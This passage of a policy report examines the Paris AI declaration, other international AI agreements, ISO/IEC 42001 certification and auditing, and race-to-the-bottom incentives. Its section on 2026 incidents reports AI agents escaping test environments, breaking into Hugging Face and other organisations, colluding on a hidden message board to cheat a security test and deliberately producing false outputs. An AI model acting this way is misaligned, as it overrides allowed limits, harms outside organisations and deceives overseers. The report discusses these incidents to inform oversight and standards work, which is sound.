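Only three of the nine companies have their headquarters in a country that signed: Cohere in Canada, Mistral AI in France and Synthesia in Britain. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Hugging Face are based in the United States, Black Forest Labs in Germany and Domyn in Italy. The signatory governments can still regulate what these companies sell in their markets, but have much less power over a model that OpenAI is training or using internally in the United States.

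### What the declaration commits them to

No clause is legally binding, so the useful distinction is between firm promises and statements that something would be a good idea.

| Subject | Firmest wording | What weakens it | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | All three groups (policymakers, researchers and developers) "are committed to establishing" it | No deadline, and nobody is responsible for the draft | Not until a draft exists |
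| Publishing results | Signatories "agree to publish" non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository | Signatories decide what is sensitive | Yes |
| Safety standards | Signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognise | An authority may not have recognised any | Only where a recognised standard exists |
| Independent evaluation | Developers "commit to disclose" capabilities, limitations and known risks | They support outside evaluation only "where appropriate" | Partly |
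| Shutdown | Developers "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms" | Covers only operations "within their control" | Yes, with access to the developer's systems |
| Incident warning | All three groups "are committed to" information sharing and early warning | They only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents | No, because there is no time limit |
| Whistleblowers | Governments "commit to offer" secure, confidential channels | Applies to concerns about systemic risks, raised on reasonable grounds | Yes |
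| Liability | Governments "recognize the need" for clear rules on large-scale damage | No promise to pass a law | No |

The common framework is the most important part for standards. Signatories want common technical standards to support it, with a focus on dangerous misuse and loss of control. They recognise that the international network of AI safety institutes can help make results comparable, but they don't ask it to write anything. The institutes' joint tests have shown that making results comparable would take a lot of work, even for simple benchmarks.

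The clause on safety standards has the strictest wording but may have the least effect. There are hardly any recognised standards for general-purpose models to comply with. It is also unclear which authorities' standards count. The "competent national authorities" for OpenAI would most naturally be American, but the United States did not sign. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, the European Commission, which is not a national authority, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The signatories could fix this by publishing a list of the standards and authorities they mean.

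The governments accepted weaker terms on independent evaluation than some of them had asked for in September. The September call was for mandatory testing before release and "sufficient access" for qualified evaluators. In Paris, developers agreed to support independent evaluation where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing practices. A company that gives testers a few days with a nearly finished model could reasonably claim to do this already. The companies did not sign the September call, so the softer wording may have been needed to get them to sign in Paris.

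The shutdown clause is firmer, and it usefully covers training and internal use. But developers can't shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. The bracketed examples include "restrictions", so a company might count a limit on a model's internet access as a fail-safe mechanism. TS 8200, the specification on controllability, could supply some of the missing detail, such as what counts as a safe state. A standard would still have to specify who can order a shutdown and how quickly the model must stop.

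Developers also acknowledged the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards. One technique, abliteration, alters the weights of an open model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The declaration imposes no specific duty to prevent this, and it supports open-weight development for its benefits.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Both companies later signed the declaration in Paris. If this happened again, the declaration's clause on warnings would not specify how soon OpenAI had to warn Hugging Face, which government it had to tell or what the report had to contain. Signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

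EU law is already more useful here. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, how these affected the EU and what they changed afterwards. It also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

The whistleblower clause gives the nine governments a clear task, since anyone can check whether a reporting channel exists. It will help an engineer in London more than one in San Francisco, because a foreign government can receive a report from California in confidence but can't stop an American employer from firing the person who sent it.

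### The G7, the United Nations and the Council of Europe

Several other agreements cover some of the same ground.

| | Who takes part | What it does | Role in standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 governments; developers from any country can report | Voluntary code of conduct and public questionnaire | Gives developers common questions, with no pass mark |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Reviews evidence without prescribing policy | Could supply evidence for thresholds |
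| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and other groups | Holds discussions | Can build support for a standard but not set one |
| Council of Europe convention | Countries that ratify, in Europe and beyond | Legal duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Leaves technical requirements to others |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries that signed its founding agreement | Promotes cooperation and governance | Not yet clear |
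| Technology Stability Board | Canada has proposed it to the G7 and G20 | Would evaluate models before release | Could choose common tests |

The Hiroshima process began in 2023, when Japan chaired the G7. Its code of conduct asks developers to assess risks, secure their models and report incidents. Since 2025, the OECD has collected and published developers' answers to a questionnaire about how they do this. Readers can compare companies' answers to the same question, which is difficult with policies that each company organises in its own way. However, no one audits the answers, and a company can complete the questionnaire even if it reports doing very little. If the Paris signatories want a standard format for their evaluation results, they could extend the questionnaire to include measured results, with the test method and model version.

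The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel deals only with non-military AI, and it can report what the evidence shows but can't recommend what governments should do. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) argued that the roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists, but the harder problem is getting governments to follow one.

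On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that the industry "must not accept too much technological risk" for the sake of AI's benefits, according to AFP's *At UN, OpenAI's Altman calls 'for extreme care' in AI* (2026). The Council is the only UN body that can impose legal duties on every member, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so in practice it could act on frontier models only after those two had reached an understanding.

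Two months later, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted them to share information about serious incidents and near misses. Participants proposed regional pools of computer chips to give poorer countries basic computing power. These pools could also help with safety standards, because countries need computing power to repeat others' tests.

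The one-year deadline is a request, and no government has to meet it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so someone else will have to pursue the deadline.

The Council of Europe convention has the strongest legal force of these instruments. Countries that ratify it must have measures to identify and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But it sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities, and each country can apply its duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies in another way. A meeting of the parties reviews how the convention works but can't fine a developer. The convention could give a government a legal reason to adopt a frontier standard once one exists.

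The newest text, the Dumfries House Principles, has no regulatory role. The principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, published them on 4 December 2026. Contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, the last two of which are not on the Paris list. The principles call for prudence at the frontier and human accountability, but they do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). They may help someone explain why a standard is necessary, but not test a model against it.

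### China's organisation

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), it will be an independent intergovernmental body based in the city. Its aims are to promote cooperation, keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair, and spread the benefits. China's foreign ministry has linked the organization to the wishes of the Global South and to closing the gap between countries with and without advanced AI.

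This gives the organisation more countries than the Paris Declaration and a permanent home. No developers are among its signatories, and the China Daily account of the agreement mentions no power to inspect companies, approve models or issue binding standards. China already works through ISO, IEC and ITU, so the organisation may help its members adopt those bodies' standards. It could also promote Chinese tests to countries that have none of their own. Its first work programme and budget will be a better basis for assessing it than its founding aims.

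China supports UN-led governance and criticizes American export controls on advanced chips. Zeng and colleagues, in a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, call such restrictions a zero-sum approach that leaves less room for cooperation. The report is not a government statement, but it follows the official position closely. In any wider bargain on safety, China would therefore probably want access to technology, access that the United States has little wish to offer.

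### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada wants a new international board for AI, modelled on the one the G20 countries created for finance in 2009, after the financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. It has no treaty and can't fine anyone. Instead, its members agree on standards, review one another's progress and publish a yearly list of the banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. National regulators then apply stricter rules to those banks.

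Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the board Canada has proposed would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). This goes further than the Financial Stability Board, which does not inspect a bank's products before they go on sale. To test models itself, the new board would need its own specialists, secure computers and access to unreleased models, and developers' home governments would have to allow that access.

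A board that more closely followed the approach used in finance would be easier to set up. It could decide which AI models need the strictest tests and choose the test protocols. National AI safety institutes could run the tests, and the board could compare the results. The board would still depend on each government to act when a model failed.

The consultancy Eurasia Group had earlier proposed a similar idea, a "Geotechnology Stability Board" that would work alongside a scientific panel convened by the UN. The UN now has its panel, but the board remains a proposal. Solomon discussed the board with G7 and G20 counterparts in September, and on 3 December he told reporters that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

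Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, is the board's most prominent supporter. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three non-profits that work on AI policy, have asked EU leaders to back it, together with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. Support from other governments is less certain, because talks with a minister do not amount to an endorsement and neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration mentions the board by name. In September, Solomon himself suggested that Canada was not taking a leading role, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

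### The American position after the November elections

On 22 September, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. In February, his government had voted against appointing the members of the UN scientific panel. These positions rule out American support for a powerful international regulator, at least for now, but the United States could still support some shared rules. In June, it voted for the global text on self-driving cars, which lets each country decide whether to put the rules into its own law. A proposal for frontier models is more likely to win American support if it works the same way.

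After Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement because it believed a weaker Trump and public anger at technology companies would help, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but expected it to take time.

The elections have made American rules more likely but have done little for an international agreement. The president still conducts foreign policy, and a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The new Congress can pass a domestic law that requires testing before release, but Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress has more freedom over money and could give CAISI, the American institute that tests advanced models, a larger budget for work on shared tests.

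The EU is pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The United States will chair the G7 in 2027 and can keep the subject off the agenda, but Britain, which signed in Paris, will chair the G20. The G20 includes China and created the Financial Stability Board.

### A checklist for judging a declaration

Readers can use four questions to tell whether a declaration is likely to change what companies do or mainly records good intentions. The last column contains invented wording for an agreement on incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

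| Test | Question | Paris Declaration | Wording that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named body | Who has to do the work? | Recognises the institutes' network but gives it no task | "The network of institutes will publish a common form for incident reports" |
| Deadline | When must it be finished? | None | "by 30 June 2027" |
| Measurable duty | Would two outsiders agree on whether a signatory had complied? | Yes for the public repository and whistleblower channels; mostly no elsewhere | "Developers will report any break-in by their models to the affected organisation and its government within 24 hours of discovering it" |
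| Consequence | What happens to a signatory that fails? | Nothing | "Signatory governments will not buy new models from a developer that has missed this deadline until it has filed the report" |

A declaration can be useful without passing all four tests. In the 2024 Seoul commitments, developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. The commitments carried no penalty, but they had a deadline and a result anyone could check, so journalists and campaigners could at least name the companies that published nothing. If negotiators can secure only two of the four, a measurable duty and a deadline are probably the best choice, because outsiders can then apply some pressure. A penalty for breaking a vague promise is less useful, since the signatories will argue about whether anyone broke it.

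## Checking that companies comply

A duty with a deadline changes what a company does only if someone checks whether the company has met it. The four common methods differ mainly in who does the checking.

| Method | Who checks | When it is enough | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The company | A false claim would do little harm, or customers would soon notice | No outsider looks until something goes wrong |
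| Customer audit | A buyer, or someone the buyer hires | The buyer has expertise and enough influence to get access | Small buyers have neither |
| Independent certification | A certification body | Many buyers want the same assurance about how a company works | The company chooses and pays its auditor |
| Government inspection | A regulator with legal powers | The harm could reach people who aren't customers, or the evidence is secret | It needs legislation and skilled staff |

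One product may need several kinds of check. A hospital can test a triage assistant on the records of its own past patients, but it can't inspect the servers of the company that developed the underlying model. That company would not want a thousand hospitals asking to inspect them, so a certificate could save everyone time. If the same model could also help someone carry out a cyberattack, the victims might have no contract with anyone involved, and only a government could demand evidence of compliance on their behalf.

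Checks on frontier developers still depend heavily on what the developers report. According to the open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, the most demanding duties in the AI Act rest on self-declarations, and the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission's AI Office has the legal power to demand documents and commission independent evaluations that include access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson said it could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. But developers generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

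### How a company gets certified to ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, sets the order of the steps. The last column shows how each step might go for the firm that sells the triage assistant.

| Step | What happens | The triage firm |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company and the certifier agree on the activities and sites to cover | Design and support of the assistant, but not the billing software |
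| Preparation | The company runs its system long enough to produce records, then does an internal audit and a management review | Four months of error reports and release records |
| Document review (stage 1) | Auditors read the policy, risk assessment and list of chosen controls, and decide whether the company is ready | They ask how the firm handles a change in the underlying model |
| Site audit (stage 2) | Auditors interview staff and examine a sample of records | They find two versions released without the emergency test |
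| Corrective action | The company fixes each problem and its cause | The firm changes its software so that no version can go out without a test result |
| Decision | Someone outside the audit team decides whether to certify | The firm gets a three-year certificate |
| Surveillance | Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter audit | They check that the new release rule works |
| Renewal | Auditors reassess the whole system before the certificate expires | They also look at how the assistant has changed in three years |

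The order matters because each step produces the evidence for the next. According to *ISO 42001 Certification in the UK*, a guide by a company that sells help with certification, smaller British firms usually budget several thousand pounds.

An audit is most likely to improve safety through the corrective action it requires. Auditors class a problem as major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can work as intended, and the company must fix it before getting a certificate. If the auditors can't confirm the fix within six months, they have to repeat stage 2. For minor problems, a credible plan to fix them is enough. The triage firm could run the two missing tests in an afternoon, but to prevent a repeat it also has to ask why staff could release an untested version and whether other products have the same weakness.

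Between visits, a certifier can carry out a special audit at short notice, for example after a complaint. It can also suspend or withdraw the certificate, or narrow its scope.

A certificate may cover only some of a company's services. The one that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, received in November 2024 covered four AI services, and a surveillance audit a year later produced no findings. Customers can't rely on that result for any other AWS service.

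### Checking the certifier

ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, adds rules for AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1. It covers what auditors have to know, how certifiers stay impartial, how long an audit must take and what a certificate should contain (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that auditors need specific competence criteria because the market is new. An auditor experienced in factory quality systems may not know that a model can score well on a test because the answers were in its training data.

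A certifier can undercut its rivals by selling shorter audits, and a customer that mainly wants the logo may be willing to buy one. An annex to the standard therefore requires certifiers to use a set method for calculating audit time, and another annex gives worked examples.

Certifiers may not advise the companies they audit. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from the Indian accreditation body, quotes the clause that forbids providing company-specific consultancy and recommending particular solutions. An auditor may tell the triage firm that it has no procedure for testing new versions, but may not tell it which testing software to buy, because the auditor would later have to judge its own advice. The rule does not remove the larger conflict of interest, since the firm still pays the certifier and can choose another next time.

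BSI was the first certifier accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by both the British accreditation body, UKAS, and the Dutch one, RvA, according to its press release on ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*. In the release, BSI warns of a "wild west" of unaccredited auditors, although it has an obvious interest in saying so. Anyone can set up a company and sell certificates that may look the same as accredited ones.

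Accreditation bodies review one another so that the certificates issued under them are recognized abroad. These reviews now come under Global ACI, the successor to the laboratory accreditation group ILAC, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* page. A Dutch hospital can trust a certificate from a certifier that UKAS accredited without investigating the certifier itself. Regulators aren't bound by this recognition, and in the EU an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, whoever issued it.

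Before relying on a certificate, a buyer should check that it carries an accreditation mark, that it hasn't expired and that its scope includes the product on offer.

### Who holds one

GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 1,474,118 certificates for quality management (ISO 9001), 676,232 for environmental management (ISO 14001) and 96,709 for information security (ISO/IEC 27001). ISO/IEC 42001 isn't among the 16 standards listed, so there is no comparable total for AI. The totals for the older standards also call for caution. The ISO 9001 figure rose 76% from 837,978 in 2023, probably more because of a change in who reported data than because of new certificates.

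Known holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates include AI developers and large users of AI. The AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* page lists Anthropic, certified in January 2025, followed by IBM for its Granite models, the automation company UiPath and Changi Airport in Singapore. The consultancy KPMG (2026) announced that its Canadian firm had been certified and plans to share what it learned with clients. Certification is partly advertising for a consultancy, so it has a reason to pay for a certificate even if its own AI poses little risk.

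### What a sample can miss

Auditors rarely have time to examine everything. Suppose a company runs 200 AI systems, 10 of which break the standard, and an auditor examines 20 at random. The probability that the first system complies is 190/200. If it does, the probability that the second complies is 189/199, and so on. Multiplying the 20 fractions gives 0.34, so the auditor has about a one-in-three chance of missing all 10 systems that break the standard.

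| Systems examined | Chance of missing all 10 faulty systems |
|---|---|
| 20 | 34% |
| 40 | 10% |
| 51 | just under 5% |
| 60 | 2.6% |

The auditor would have to examine about a quarter of the systems to bring the risk below 5%. Three yearly visits can achieve much the same if the auditor picks 20 different systems each time, but the faulty ones might stay in use until the third year. If only one of the 200 systems is faulty, a sample of 20 will miss it 90% of the time. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find widespread carelessness but is unlikely to find a single dangerous system.

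The most likely result of the first audit, at 40%, is that the auditor finds exactly one of the 10 faulty systems. If the company repairs only that one, nine remain. An auditor who insists on a search for the same fault in the other systems can find far more of them without a larger sample.

Auditors can also focus their samples on high-risk systems. If all 10 faulty systems are among the company's 50 riskiest, and the auditor takes all 20 from that group, the chance of missing all 10 falls to 0.3%. But if the faults are in systems the company wrongly classed as low-risk, the auditor will find none. A sensible compromise is to take most of the sample from the high-risk group and the rest at random. The auditor, not the company, should select the sample, and should first check that the list of systems is complete.

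### Whether audits change anything

The best evidence on auditors' conflicts of interest comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants in the comparison group chose and paid their own auditors, as usual. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors could also earn more for accurate reports.

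Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Repeat measurements showed that 59% actually did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest reduction that came mainly from the worst polluters.

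The Gujarat experiment shows that people with the same job can report very different results when their income no longer depends on the company they are checking. It changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't mean that most AI certificates are false, since a certifier that values its accreditation has more to lose than the Gujarat auditors had.

It is harder to tell whether certification itself changes what companies do. Well-run companies can get certified more easily, so certified companies might perform better even if certification had no effect. Researchers try to account for this by comparing certified companies with uncertified ones that were similar beforehand. Levine and Toffel (2010) did this with nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment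 grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Those with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their emissions more than the others, even after the researchers accounted for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record. This suggests that certification itself has some effect. However, the researchers could account only for differences they could measure, and a new manager who cares about pollution could be the reason for both the certificate and the improvement.

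Auditors could be assigned at random in AI too, but a law or a large government buyer would have to require it, because under a voluntary scheme a company that dislikes its auditor can go without the certificate. Repeat checks would work best for tests with a fixed method, such as measuring the share of emergencies that a triage assistant misses. They would work less well for judgements about whether managers take risk seriously, because two honest auditors may disagree. In Gujarat the plants also answered to a regulator that could act on the reports, and an AI auditor's findings will matter less if nobody is required to read them.

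### The security-test incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected a break-in by an AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the models had got out of an isolated test environment.

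Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a security test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test was scored. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), more than 7% of the transcripts contained false outputs that agents had deliberately produced. Those examples were easy to spot, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in changing the original transcripts. Still, auditors who work from logs should make sure that the system they are auditing can't write to those logs.

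The investigators took no payment, but they depended on OpenAI for access. Their agreement did not cover how well the company's safeguards worked or how good its own investigation was, the subjects a compliance auditor would most want to examine.

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. An outside evaluator's test environment was open to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told it wasn't. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. For most evaluations, the company had run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests. The paper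 also blamed the models' behaviour, including their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

Anthropic's search shows why a complete list matters. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported that Anthropic came across the batch in August, while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Checking more transcripts from the first set would not have uncovered it. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for at least eight weeks, gives investigators access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information with them.

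### What the European Commission has asked

Officials said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to a report carried by Euronext. In August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

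OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's questions to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Uuk notes that its follow-up questions in November also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. People quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) said it was also preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January.

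The outcome may depend on whether the AI Act applied at all. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack therefore probably falls outside the duty to report incidents. The people quoted by Stanciuc suggested that the attack could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but it isn't clear whether that includes a test that reaches the real world by accident. If the exemption applies, the EU's main reporting duty would not cover the period when developers know least about what a model will do.

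### Which clause would have caught the fault

| Fault | Nearest existing clause | Would it have caught the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Test environment open to the internet | Controls on suppliers and testing in ISO/IEC 42001; network controls in ISO/IEC 27001 | Only if the scope included outside evaluators and someone tried the connection |
| Little monitoring while tests were running | Monitoring and event logs in ISO/IEC 42001 | Probably not, because the company decides how much to monitor |
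| Agents acting beyond their task | None in SC 42's published standards | No |
| Late warning | Article 55 of the AI Act; the Code of Practice gives five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach | No, because the deadline starts only when the developer knows its model was involved |

Anthropic had held its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for about a year when the first of its four incidents took place. The incident clearly shows that a certified company can have a serious gap in its safety procedures. It doesn't prove that the auditors were careless, since the certificate may not have covered tests on another organisation's computers.

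Anthropic has since asked outside evaluators to verify before every evaluation that their environments are isolated. A standard could make this a clause that an auditor can check: "Before each test, the tester must try to reach an outside address from inside the environment, keep the dated result, and not start if the attempt succeeds." This check would probably have caught the open connection, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which broke out of an environment that was meant to be sealed. To stop that kind of escape, the standard would also need to require live monitoring that can halt a test, and regular drills in which staff stage a harmless escape and time the system's response.

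### Making incident reports useful

Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", a phrase open to interpretation. OpenAI filed a report about agents that took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Commission confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without knowing when a report was filed, outsiders can't judge whether it was late, so regulators should publish at least the dates of the incident, its discovery and the report.

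A report must also contain enough detail to explain the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that voluntary databases usually leave out sensitive evidence such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. For example, the OECD's entry *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) has a short AI-generated summary, which is enough to count the incident but not to find out which safeguard failed. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so a short factual report should come first.

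Developers can't publish the full record of an incident, since some of it would help attackers or expose the victim's weaknesses. They could give it to a regulator and an independent investigator, and publish a summary of the cause and the remedy. Certified companies should also have to tell their certifier about any serious incident within a few days. The certifier could then carry out a special audit immediately instead of waiting for the next routine visit, which might be 11 months away.

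## How competition weakens safety rules and what a common standard changes

Thorough testing and prompt incident reports cost time and money, and a company that pays for them may lose business to one that doesn't. The argument that this leads to a race to the bottom depends on four claims: that safety work is costly, that much of the harm it prevents would fall on people other than the company and its customers, that rivals that skip the work gain an advantage, and that nobody can make all the competitors do it. If all four are true, companies will do less safety work than they would choose to do if they could hold one another to the same rules. Governments face a similar problem when they compete for investment.

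Any of these claims can be false in a particular market. A hospital that tests triage assistants before buying one will prefer the more accurate product, so the careful firm gains. But customers can't see how well a developer guards its model weights, and a theft would mostly hurt other people. The argument that competition weakens safety is therefore stronger for security than for accuracy.

### A game with two firms

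Suppose two firms each decide whether to be careful or cut corners. The table gives their profits in invented units.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | 6 each | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| Firm A cuts corners | A gets 8, B gets 2 | 4 each |

Firm A earns 2 more by cutting corners on safety, whatever firm B does: 8 instead of 6 if B is careful, and 4 instead of 2 if B isn't. B faces the same choice, so both cut corners and earn 4 each, although each would earn 6 if both were careful.

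A standard can reverse the choice if a firm that cuts corners expects to lose more than 2 through fines, lawsuits or cancelled contracts. If inspectors catch a quarter of offenders, the penalty must exceed 8, because a quarter of 8 is 2. If they catch only one in 20, it must exceed 40. That may be more than the firm can pay, in which case the standard will work only if inspection improves.

A penalty that is too small may be worse than none. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals at those six roughly doubled, probably because parents came to see the fine as a price for extra care. Companies may respond differently from parents, but a small fine could similarly lead them to treat breaking a safety rule as an ordinary business expense.

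The result is different if the standard covers only firm A. With a penalty of 10 and a 25% chance of detection, A's expected penalty for cutting corners is 2.5, so it is careful. B still cuts corners. A now earns 2 and B earns 8, whereas both earned 4 before the standard. A is safer but has good reason to lobby against the standard or move abroad. If customers switch to B, the public may gain very little.

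Firms that compete for many years can sometimes stay careful without ending up worse off. Suppose each of two firms is careful until the other cuts corners, and then cuts corners forever. Cutting corners first raises a firm's payoff by 2 once but lowers it by 2 in every later round, so the firm does better by staying careful if the chance of another round is always above one-half. Each firm must be able to see what the other is doing, and a standard with independent audits could help with that. The arrangement won't work if a firm thinks one big lead would end the competition.

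### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that kind of competition as a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster.

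A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If they all choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But lowering safety also makes its own victory more dangerous, which reduces its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is 1 or more, the teams choose full safety. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity.

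The table applies the paper's formulas to four cases and gives the probability of disaster in each.

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

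Information increases the danger because teams use it to judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak reduces its safety precautions to catch up. If all teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, so the winner is reckless when the lead is narrow. The last row is an exception because making all capabilities public is safer there than each team knowing only its own, although it is still safest if no team knows any capability, including its own.

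Under a common standard, reports on safety measures can reassure rivals, but published capability scores may show them how close the race is. A regulator could collect the scores in confidence, though Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make trust and agreements harder to build. Public benchmarks also already reveal a lot about leading models.

A minimum safety level would limit the risk of disaster whatever the teams knew. If every team had to keep *s* at 0.9 or above, the risk could not exceed 10%. The model assumes that someone can enforce this minimum, that only one team can win and that all safety work slows a team down. In the real market, several developers release new AI systems every few months, and some safety work makes a product easier to sell. The model can help identify what could make a race dangerous, but its percentages aren't forecasts.

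### Changing the incentives

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that existing incentives for responsible development may be too weak and that competition can weaken them further. It identifies five conditions that make cooperation between companies more likely: they trust one another, gain a lot if all cooperate, lose a lot if none do, lose little if they cooperate alone, and gain little by cheating.

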